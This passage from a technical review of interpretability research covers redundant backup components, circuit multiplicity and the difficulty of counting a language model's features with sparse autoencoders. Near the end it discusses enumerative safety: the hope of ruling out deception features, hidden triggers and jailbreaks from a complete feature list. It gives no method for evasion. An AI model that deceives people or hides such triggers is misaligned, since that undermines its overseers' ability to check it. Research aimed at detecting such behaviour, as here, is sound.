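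A more sensitive measurement of the intact model wouldn't necessarily reveal a dormant backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup can have the same activation, the same effect on the output when slightly changed, and the same single-deletion effect as an irrelevant component, and differ from it only after the main component is deleted. Testing every combination of components soon becomes impossible as the combinations get larger. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, but about 10¹⁶ sets of eleven, which is how many name movers and backups there are in total.

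The effect is large. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also removed the eight backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the eleven heads' individual effects.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case among the connections between GPT-2's components. Removing any one of three connections left accuracy on the IOI task at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, almost the same as removing all three. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the damaged model tended to choose the wrong one. The effects of removing each connection separately add up to 0.4 percentage points, compared with 68.8 for removing all three together.

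### Early measurements of self-repair

Self-repair is when later parts of a model compensate for a deletion. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it recalled facts. After they deleted one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer. The model also has MLP layers, which are layers of neurons between the attention layers. The late MLP layers normally lowered the score of the most likely word, but they lowered it less after the deletion. In the middle of the model, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

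The negative name movers have a similar effect. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that one of these heads lowers the score of a word that has appeared in the text if earlier components already predict it. Deleting those components leaves the head with nothing to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads on general text. They deleted a head and compared the fall in the next word's score with the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and deleting a head sometimes raised the score.

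Roughly 30% of the effect came from normalisation, a step that divides the hidden state by its overall size before the model calculates the scores. Deleting a head usually makes the hidden state smaller, so dividing by the smaller size amplifies everything that remains, even if no other component takes over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to small sets of neurons that stopped counteracting the deleted head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

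### Counterweights in larger models

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this has a common explanation. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer.

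Instead of only deleting this core signal, they varied its strength λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it contains no information about the answer, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. Between these limits, the contribution E of a later component followed roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part independent of the core, and γ is a fixed coefficient. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, a component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing in the intact model, 1 when the core's signal is absent, and 2 when it is reversed. In a deletion experiment, this component would look like a dormant backup switching on, although it responds to the core in the same way throughout.

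Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a coefficient clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The proportion may not hold for the models as a whole, because the team selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Better evidence for the straight line is that it predicted contributions at signal strengths the team had not used to fit it, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the team checked in the larger models, much less than in the earlier work.

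*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found a gradual response. As it removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time, the backup response grew and copy suppression faded almost to zero. In the Pythia, OPT and Llama models, the amount of repair did not match the contribution removed.

If backups respond to the loss of a main component, analysts can use that response to find them. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how much the effect of deleting each one grew after they had removed the name movers. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the ranking depends on knowing which main components to remove.

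They also repeated the completeness test for one set K, the three name movers. The difference between circuit and model was 0.47 without the backups, 0.30 with the documented backups, and 0.24 with the eight highest-ranked heads instead. These heads completed the circuit slightly better than the documented backups did, but the test covers only one of the 67 million sets. In each of eight other language models, the heads chosen by the method completed a circuit of induction heads better than random heads did. They did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

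### One circuit or many

Redundancy also raises the question of whether a behaviour has only one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to examine nearly exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations of their neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

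The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Part of this multiplicity arises because Méloux and colleagues tested circuits only for faithfulness, accepting any circuit that gave the right answers on its own. In the example with components A, B and C, six circuits pass this test, because any set containing A or B is enough. Only {A, B} is also complete and minimal in the sense of Wang and colleagues. Choosing the smallest faithful circuit instead would leave a tie between {A} and {B}. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar tie, in which a symmetry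 of the model swaps two minimal explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them. Requiring completeness would break ties between redundant parts, but each circuit could still have many interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several valid explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network. However, finding one sufficient circuit does not justify a claim of completeness.

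Experiments on language models have produced conflicting results on how much alternative circuits differ. Chen and colleagues found two sets of connections in GPT-2 that each performed the IOI task with 100% accuracy. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. They argue that both sets are active in the intact model, unlike dormant backups. However, removing either set left the model with about 46% accuracy, even though most of the other set remained. The two sets are therefore not spares in the sense of A and B.

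The circuits may also have more in common than their small overlap suggests. Twenty such circuits shared only 11 connections, but those 11 alone gave an accuracy above 90%. Chen and colleagues reply that even the three most important connections are dispensable. When they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they could find good circuits without those three connections. For the combined task, circuits without them averaged only 52%.

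Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for continuing repeated sequences from five Pythia models. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but each also worked for the other words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search algorithm picks one of many equivalent sets of connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats a circuit as a product of the model and the estimation procedure.

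Other results suggest that the differences between circuits can be real. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit for one variant of a task can perform poorly on another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, but less common when it was high.

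The results also depend on whether circuits are made of whole components or individual neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers were similar across examples of a task, but deleting one task's circuit hurt performance on unrelated tasks about as much as on that task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example.

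### Predicting the number of backups

No theory predicted how many backup heads GPT-2 small would have before Wang and colleagues counted them. They suggested afterwards that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing heads. McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause. They speculated that training occasionally breaks components, which would also favour robustness.

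Rushing and Nanda proposed the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer tries to improve a running guess of the next word. Several heads can then perform the same task, and a later one acts if an earlier one has not. The hypothesis predicts that self-repair occurs, but not how many heads take part. As support, they observed that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text. But induction and previous-token heads did not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis may apply only to some tasks.

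If the backup heads normally serve other functions on other text, the number of backups in the IOI task may depend on what else the model has learned. Theories of redundancy in wide layers do not cover this case, because they describe neurons within one layer, while the backup heads are in different layers and share a task only on some texts.

Ahmad and colleagues come closest to a prediction. They compared the direction in which the core neurons write to the hidden state with the directions that later components read. Closer matches tended to have a larger absolute value of the coefficient γ, with a rank correlation of 0.73. An analyst could therefore estimate, before deleting anything, which components will respond most strongly. But the estimate requires the weights of a trained model and does not distinguish counterweights from components that reinforce the core. It also only ranks the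 components, so counting backups would still require a cut-off.

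## Counting a language model's features with sparse autoencoders

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so an analyst looking for backup heads has a full list of candidates. No such list exists for features, because superposition lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. The number of entries in the dictionary is not necessarily the number of features in the model.

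### How the dictionary gets its size

To train an SAE, an analyst runs the language model on a large amount of text and records the hidden state x at one layer for every token. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the SAE then computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each i is one entry in the dictionary, called a latent. The vector eᵢ and the number bᵢ determine when the latent is active, and dᵢ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts all of these, and the constant vector c, to reduce the average of

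|x − x̂|² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · |dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise reduce it by making the activations tiny and the directions long. Some newer designs limit activity directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k most active latents for each token and has no penalty.

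The number of latents is fixed before training. Training can leave some of them unused but cannot add any, so an SAE with a million latents cannot reveal more than a million features. The loss doesn't determine a natural size either. Templeton and colleagues found that the best dictionary size for a given computing budget grew with the budget, roughly as a power law. The size of a dictionary therefore depends largely on how much compute the analyst has.

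### Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Each explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden state, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. Many latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive |
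|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

A dictionary 32 times larger had only about 11 times as many working latents. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to leave fewer dead latents, so the count of 12 million working latents is not evidence that the SAE had run out of features.

They also tested coverage against lists of known concepts. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents on the last token, and had a language model describe what activates each one. A person then judged whether any description was specific to the concept, so a latent for physicists of the mid-20th century would not count as a Feynman latent.

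In the best-known result, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model evidently represented some boroughs that the dictionary lacked.

Whether a concept had a latent depended mainly on how often it occurred in text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, this frequency was a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

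The quantization model predicts that networks learn skills in this same order, from common to rare. But here the order may be a property of the SAE rather than of Claude. The SAEs were trained on text similar to Claude's training data, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept had to be common enough for Claude to learn it or for the SAE to learn it. The borough example suggests that the limit came at least partly from the SAE.

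The threshold also complicates the count of dead latents. A latent that activates once in 12 million tokens on average has a 43% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million, so some latents counted as dead may just activate rarely.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

If SAEs uncovered a fixed set of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

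Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors eᵢ and matching by decoder vectors dᵢ both gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

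Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Together, the nine SAEs must therefore contain at least about 125,000 different latents, nearly four times as many as any one of them can hold. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as the number of seeds increased, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

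Many unmatched latents had clear meanings, although they were harder to interpret on average. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, whereas its closest partner in the other SAE responded to stray characters inside longer words. The latents that were active least often tended to be unmatched, as expected if each SAE finds the common features and a random selection of the rare ones. However, a significant number of unmatched latents were active more often than those that all nine SAEs shared.

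### Splitting and merging

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes what the latents mean. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, which is called feature splitting. If a larger dictionary only split latents, it would describe the same features in more detail, and the smaller dictionary could still be complete, though coarse.

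Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, checked this by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time, a method they called stitching. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there. The result depended mostly on the latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE, so they used a threshold of 0.7 to separate the two cases in GPT-2 small.

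When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of them were new by this test. One of these new latents responded to the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller dictionary had no latent. The other 879 represented much the same features as the original 768, so part of the increase in size came from using more latents to describe old features.

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this merging with an example in which a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can instead use nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active at a time.

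The penalty on activity favours the second arrangement. If "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single blue-square latent can point along their sum, which has length √2, so its penalty is only 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly, so an analyst could correctly count either six or nine features in the same model. With ten colours and ten shapes, the counts would be 20 and 100.

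*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) argues from the same tendency that once a dictionary has tens of millions of latents, far more than the language has words, nothing pushes the SAE to find a small set of basic meanings from which the others could be built.

To test whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When they gave a language model descriptions of the entries that made up a latent, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is partial.

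### Absorption

Feature absorption changes when a latent is active but, unlike splitting and merging, not how many latents there are. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses India and Asia as an example. Every mention of India is also a mention of Asia, so both latents should be active. But if the India latent's direction includes the direction for Asia, the Asia latent can stay off, which lowers the penalty as it does for blue squares. The apparent Asia latent is then a latent for Asia except India.

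Absorption distorts estimates of a feature's share of the activity. Counting how often the Asia latent is active would underestimate how often the model represents Asia, and an analyst who used the latent as a detector would miss every country whose own latent had absorbed the Asia feature.

Researchers usually study absorption using the first letters of words, because the correct answer is known for every word. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found latents that seemed to respond to words starting with a particular letter but didn't respond to some of them. For those words, a latent for the specific word carried the first-letter information instead. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests, uses such a probe to rule out cases in which the model itself doesn't represent the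 letter.

Choosing a different size or sparsity reduces absorption without removing it. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), absorption becomes more common as SAEs get wider and sparser. The exception was a group of very sparse ReLU SAEs, whose latents for a letter were active on only 9% to 70% of that letter's words. No other latent covered the remaining words, so they were left out rather than absorbed.

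### The error that remains

A perfect reconstruction would at least show that the dictionary had missed nothing in the layer. In practice, error falls more and more slowly as dictionaries grow. In the GPT-2 small SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, the first doubling, from 768 latents to 1,536, reduced the squared error by 18%, while the last, from 49,152 to 98,304, reduced it by 6%.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) start from an earlier finding that a power law plus a constant fits such curves best. If that holds for larger dictionaries, some error would remain however many latents an SAE had. They studied this remaining error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

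Much of the error was predictable from the hidden state. A linear formula predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error, and another predicted 15% to 72% of the error vector, depending on the SAE. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the part of the error vector that the formula could not predict. In the middle layers, this part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the average number of active latents stayed the same. New SAEs trained on it alone gave worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the linear part. The researchers conclude that most of the features not yet learned are probably in the linear part, which shrinks as dictionaries grow. An analyst therefore cannot convert the remaining error into a number of missing features,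 or wait for it to reach zero before calling a dictionary complete.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some features need several dimensions rather than the single direction we have assumed so far. For example, language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE can represent a circle with two or three latents, or cover it with dozens that are each active on a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked how many latents such features would use up.

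They treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among the features. Suppose that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that giving it nᵢ latents reduces its loss to nᵢ^(−β). A small β means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. The SAE minimises

Σᵢ i^(−(1+α)) · nᵢ^(−β), with the nᵢ adding up to N.

At the minimum, one more latent is worth the same for every feature that has any. Setting these marginal values equal gives

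nᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

If α is smaller than β, this falls slowly enough that the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If α is larger than β, most of the latents represent the most common features, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary 100 times larger would find about 29 times as many features.

A single feature can cause the problem. In one simulation, only the most common feature could absorb latents in this way, and every other feature needed just one latent. With α = 0.5 and β much smaller, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

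Real SAEs may not have this problem. Michaud and colleagues found that when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, SAEs did not cover the shape with latents, and extra latents soon stopped helping. They don't know which shapes are typical in language models, or the true values of α and β, so they leave the question open. The model also assumes that features occupy separate dimensions, which superposition and absorption both violate.

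### Tests with known features

Researchers can avoid these uncertainties by inventing the features and generating artificial activations from them, as Elhage and colleagues did for superposition. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active ones, two numbers that no analyst of a real model would know.

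| Type of SAE | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7% to 9% |

The three types in the second row limit activity less rigidly, and Matryoshka also trains nested parts of the dictionary to work alone. When features were equally common, these three types explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them had latents close to only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. When features had unequal frequencies, which is more realistic, all four types explained 71%.

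The recovered features were almost all among the most common, which helps explain how the reconstruction could be fairly good even though so few features were recovered. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%.

They also compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with versions in which some parts stayed random or nearly random. These baselines did almost as well on standard tests. For example, they scored 0.87 on how well short descriptions fitted the latents, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs. This is good evidence that high scores on these tests don't show that a dictionary has found the model's true features. It is weaker evidence that trained directions are no better than random ones, because one of the main baselines let each direction move as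 long as its cosine with its starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. A direction that has moved to that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog". The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that SAEs trained on real models also have fewer latents than there are features. Even a perfect SAE of this size could therefore give separate latents to at most a quarter of the features.

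Each latent was scored as a detector of the feature it matched best, using the F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active exactly when the feature is. The best type of SAE averaged about 0.88. Probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the information was present in the activations. The SAEs with the best reconstruction were among the worst at matching the true features, because they used chance overlaps between directions to reduce reconstruction error.

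These tests favor SAEs in one respect, because every feature is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the failures come from the SAEs and their training, not just from wrong assumptions about language models. But the recovery rates can't be carried over to a real model, because they depend on the number of features, their frequencies and their overlaps, all of which the researchers had to choose.

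### When the true directions can be recovered

Levine asks for a theorem that would replace such trial and error. The starting point is compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. If the m feature directions are known and random, and at most s are active at once, then minimising the sum of the absolute activations recovers the active ones exactly, provided the number of dimensions is at least a constant times

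s · ln(m/s).

Ignoring the constant, this gives about 102 for the 100-dimensional test by Korznikov and colleagues and about 210 for the 768-dimensional SynthSAEBench. The first test is therefore close to the limit, or beyond it, even for someone who knows the directions. But crowding can't be the whole reason for the failures, since the TopK SAE found nearly all the directions when they were equally common.

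An SAE has to learn both the feature directions and their activations, a problem called dictionary learning. Classical theorems show that the data determine the directions, apart from their order and scale, if only a few features are active at once and they occur in varied enough combinations. Features in a language model don't meet this condition, because many of them regularly occur together.

Levine's open problem MAIS-03 concerns this case. The activations have the form

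y = Φx + ξ,

where the columns of Φ are the true directions, x holds the feature strengths and ξ is noise. An analyst minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute strengths, as an SAE does. The problem is to determine when every solution recovers the true directions, and when a solution merges features that occur together. The answer should depend on the largest overlap between two directions, the number of features active at once, the amount of data and the correlations between features.

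An example with two features shows why merging can be the best solution. Suppose the features' directions are at right angles, each feature has strength 1 when active, and the dictionary has two latents. One latent points along feature 1, and the other can point either along feature 2 or along the sum of both features. With λ = 0.1, the merged direction lowers the loss by 0.056 when both features are active and raises it by 0.47 when feature 2 is active alone. Merging therefore gives a lower average loss if feature 1 is absent less than about 11% of the time that feature 2 is active.

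A direction in between does better than either. A small tilt towards feature 1 reduces the penalty in proportion to the tilt, but increases the error when feature 2 occurs alone only in proportion to the tilt's square. So features that sometimes occur together can pull a latent slightly off its true direction long before they merge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, reconstruction cannot separate them without further assumptions, even with more data.

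### The case for SAEs

Most of these objections concern the claim that a dictionary is complete, which many uses of SAEs don't require. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John wants to be alone and asked how John feels. The two active latents with the largest effect on the answer "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Switching them off made that answer less likely. This result would stand even if the dictionary lacked millions of other features.

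A 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, listed in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. A labelled probe is usually better when the analyst already knows the concept, but an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to label. Leask and colleagues also consider SAEs useful and advise trying several sizes for each task.

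A dictionary can still reconstruct a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The dictionary in the borough test could have represented some of the remaining 40% of boroughs this way, though an analyst reading through the list of latents would still not find them.

Defenders can also question the low overlap between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in SAEs trained with the penalty on activity than in TopK SAEs, and more after longer training. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs for GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared between seeds. If a model has far more features than a dictionary has latents, two dictionaries could differ greatly even if every latent in both were a real feature. In that case, their overlap could be used to estimate the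 model's total number of features.

The main difficulty for this reply is that larger dictionaries overlapped less, whereas two samples from one fixed set should overlap more as they grow. However, Paulo and Belrose trained all sizes on the same amount of text, so the larger dictionaries may have needed longer training. Training each size to convergence before comparing them would help settle the matter.

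Researchers at Anthropic still use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A June 2026 post in the company's *Circuits Updates* calls them a valuable tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's May 2026 announcement of a newer technique, says researchers have learned a great deal from SAEs but still have to interpret their outputs.

### How many features a frontier model has

There is no reliable count of the features in any frontier model. The most direct evidence is still the 12 million live latents found in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, released in March 2024. The actual number of features in that layer could be lower, because eleven latents may describe one city, or higher, because the model could name London boroughs that had no latent.

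Larger figures are extrapolations. Templeton and colleagues estimate from the relation between frequency and coverage that finding a separate latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents, roughly 80 times as many as they had. This estimate assumes that the trend continues that far, and people who report "a billion features" can easily mistake it for a measurement.

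*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* offers a rough guess that Claude 3 Sonnet can represent 67 million features. It assumes that a model can represent about as many features as the square of its hidden state's dimension, and that Sonnet's hidden state has about 8,200 dimensions, like that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's size.

Geometry does little to narrow the range, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for far more features than any of these estimates. Any count also depends on how rare a concept can be and still be included, and on whether a blue square counts as one feature or two.

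## How to test a claim that every relevant feature was found

Without a reliable count of a model's features, it is hard to argue that the model is safe because it contains nothing harmful. Researchers proposed this argument before they had a practical tool for listing a language model's features, and they have since become much less confident in it.

### What a complete list was supposed to achieve

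In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave safety as their main practical reason for studying superposition. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. A complete list of a model's features would let analysts make statements about all of them instead of only the ones they happened to find. The list might also expose "unknown unknowns", safety problems nobody had thought to test for.

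According to a footnote, showing that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits would be more useful than showing that a model has no deception feature at all. A model that understands the world has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a crime novel. But ruling deception features out of a circuit requires a complete account of the connections as well as the features. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, similarly argue that the existence of these features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is, so researchers need to study when they activate.

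*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls enumerative safety "an ambitious dream" and presents its dictionaries as a step towards it. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes the idea as vague and highly speculative, but explains why it appealed to researchers. Machine learning usually measures average performance on familiar inputs, while a claim such as "this model will never lie" is about the worst case on any input. A complete set of features might give analysts something finite to check.

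Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more pessimistic, calling enumerative safety "extremely ambitious and likely unachievable with current techniques". Neel Nanda, who leads the company's mechanistic interpretability team, said in an interview that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. He writes that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

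Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. According to the company's one-sentence summary, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. This suggests that a list of features based on what Claude can report would leave out most of what it computes.

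Even a very large catalogue of features describes a whole model only if certain assumptions hold. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* names two: that the model computes entirely with features stored as directions, and that each feature has a single understandable meaning. The first could be true without the second, and an analyst could then list every feature and still not understand many of them.

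### Three meanings of "all features"

A claim to have found every feature can mean three things. For the 512-neuron network that adds modulo 23, it could mean that the analyst has found every *type* of feature, which is all eleven frequencies. It could mean that the analyst has found every *copy*, and so knows which neurons carry each frequency. Or it could mean that the analyst has found *everything needed for a stated behaviour*, so that the listed parts account for the network's answers.

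None of these guarantees the others. An analyst who knows only the three name movers in GPT-2 small has found the main type of component that copies the name, but not the backups. The hand-set networks of He and colleagues had almost no loss with eight of the eleven frequencies, so a list can include everything needed for a behaviour without including every possible type.

Removing a capability requires finding every copy of the relevant features, while ruling out a hidden trigger requires finding every type of feature that could act as one. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability methods use incompatible metrics, and they count evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems. The five tests below check different versions of the claim, so passing one is little evidence of passing the others.

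### Comparing the count with a prediction

If a theory predicts the number of features, an analyst can compare that prediction with the number found. For 64 neurons and 23 possible frequencies, the occupancy model gives an average of 21.7 distinct frequencies, with a standard deviation of about 1. Finding 20 is no cause for concern, because a network of this width can easily lack three. Finding 17 would be more than four standard deviations below the average, which would mean that either the search missed some frequencies or the model does not apply to this network.

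The comparison alone can't distinguish these explanations. Nanda and colleagues found far fewer frequencies in their transformer than the occupancy model predicts, but their ablations showed that the transformer depended on no others, so an incomplete search did not cause the shortfall.

A matching count is also weak evidence that every relevant feature was found. If the theory predicts eleven frequencies, a search that finds nine real ones and two mistaken ones still matches the count. The test works better when the theory predicts which features to expect, such as when a wide network should have all of them.

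This test isn't available yet for language models because no theory predicts how many features to expect. Even for networks that learn small groups, Levine notes that researchers still find out which irreps a network learns only after training it.

### Keeping or removing what was found

Analysts can also check a list by intervening on the network. They can keep only the listed parts and see whether the network still performs well, or remove those parts and see whether performance drops sharply. This tests whether the list contains everything a behaviour needs. It is less suited to finding every duplicate component, because deleting components one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other.

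The result also depends on the inputs. If a missing feature affects one input in a million, a test on 100,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of including none that would reveal it. Testing more inputs of the same kind would help find rare features, but not features that matter only in unfamiliar situations. Levine points out that training selects one of several algorithms that fit the data equally well, so two networks with the same low loss can behave differently on inputs unlike their training data.

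An incorrect explanation can pass this kind of test too. Stander and colleagues supported their coset explanation of group networks with several interventions, such as replacing the ReLU with an absolute value. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. They conclude that interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation, but only weaker evidence for it.

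### Proving a bound from the explanation

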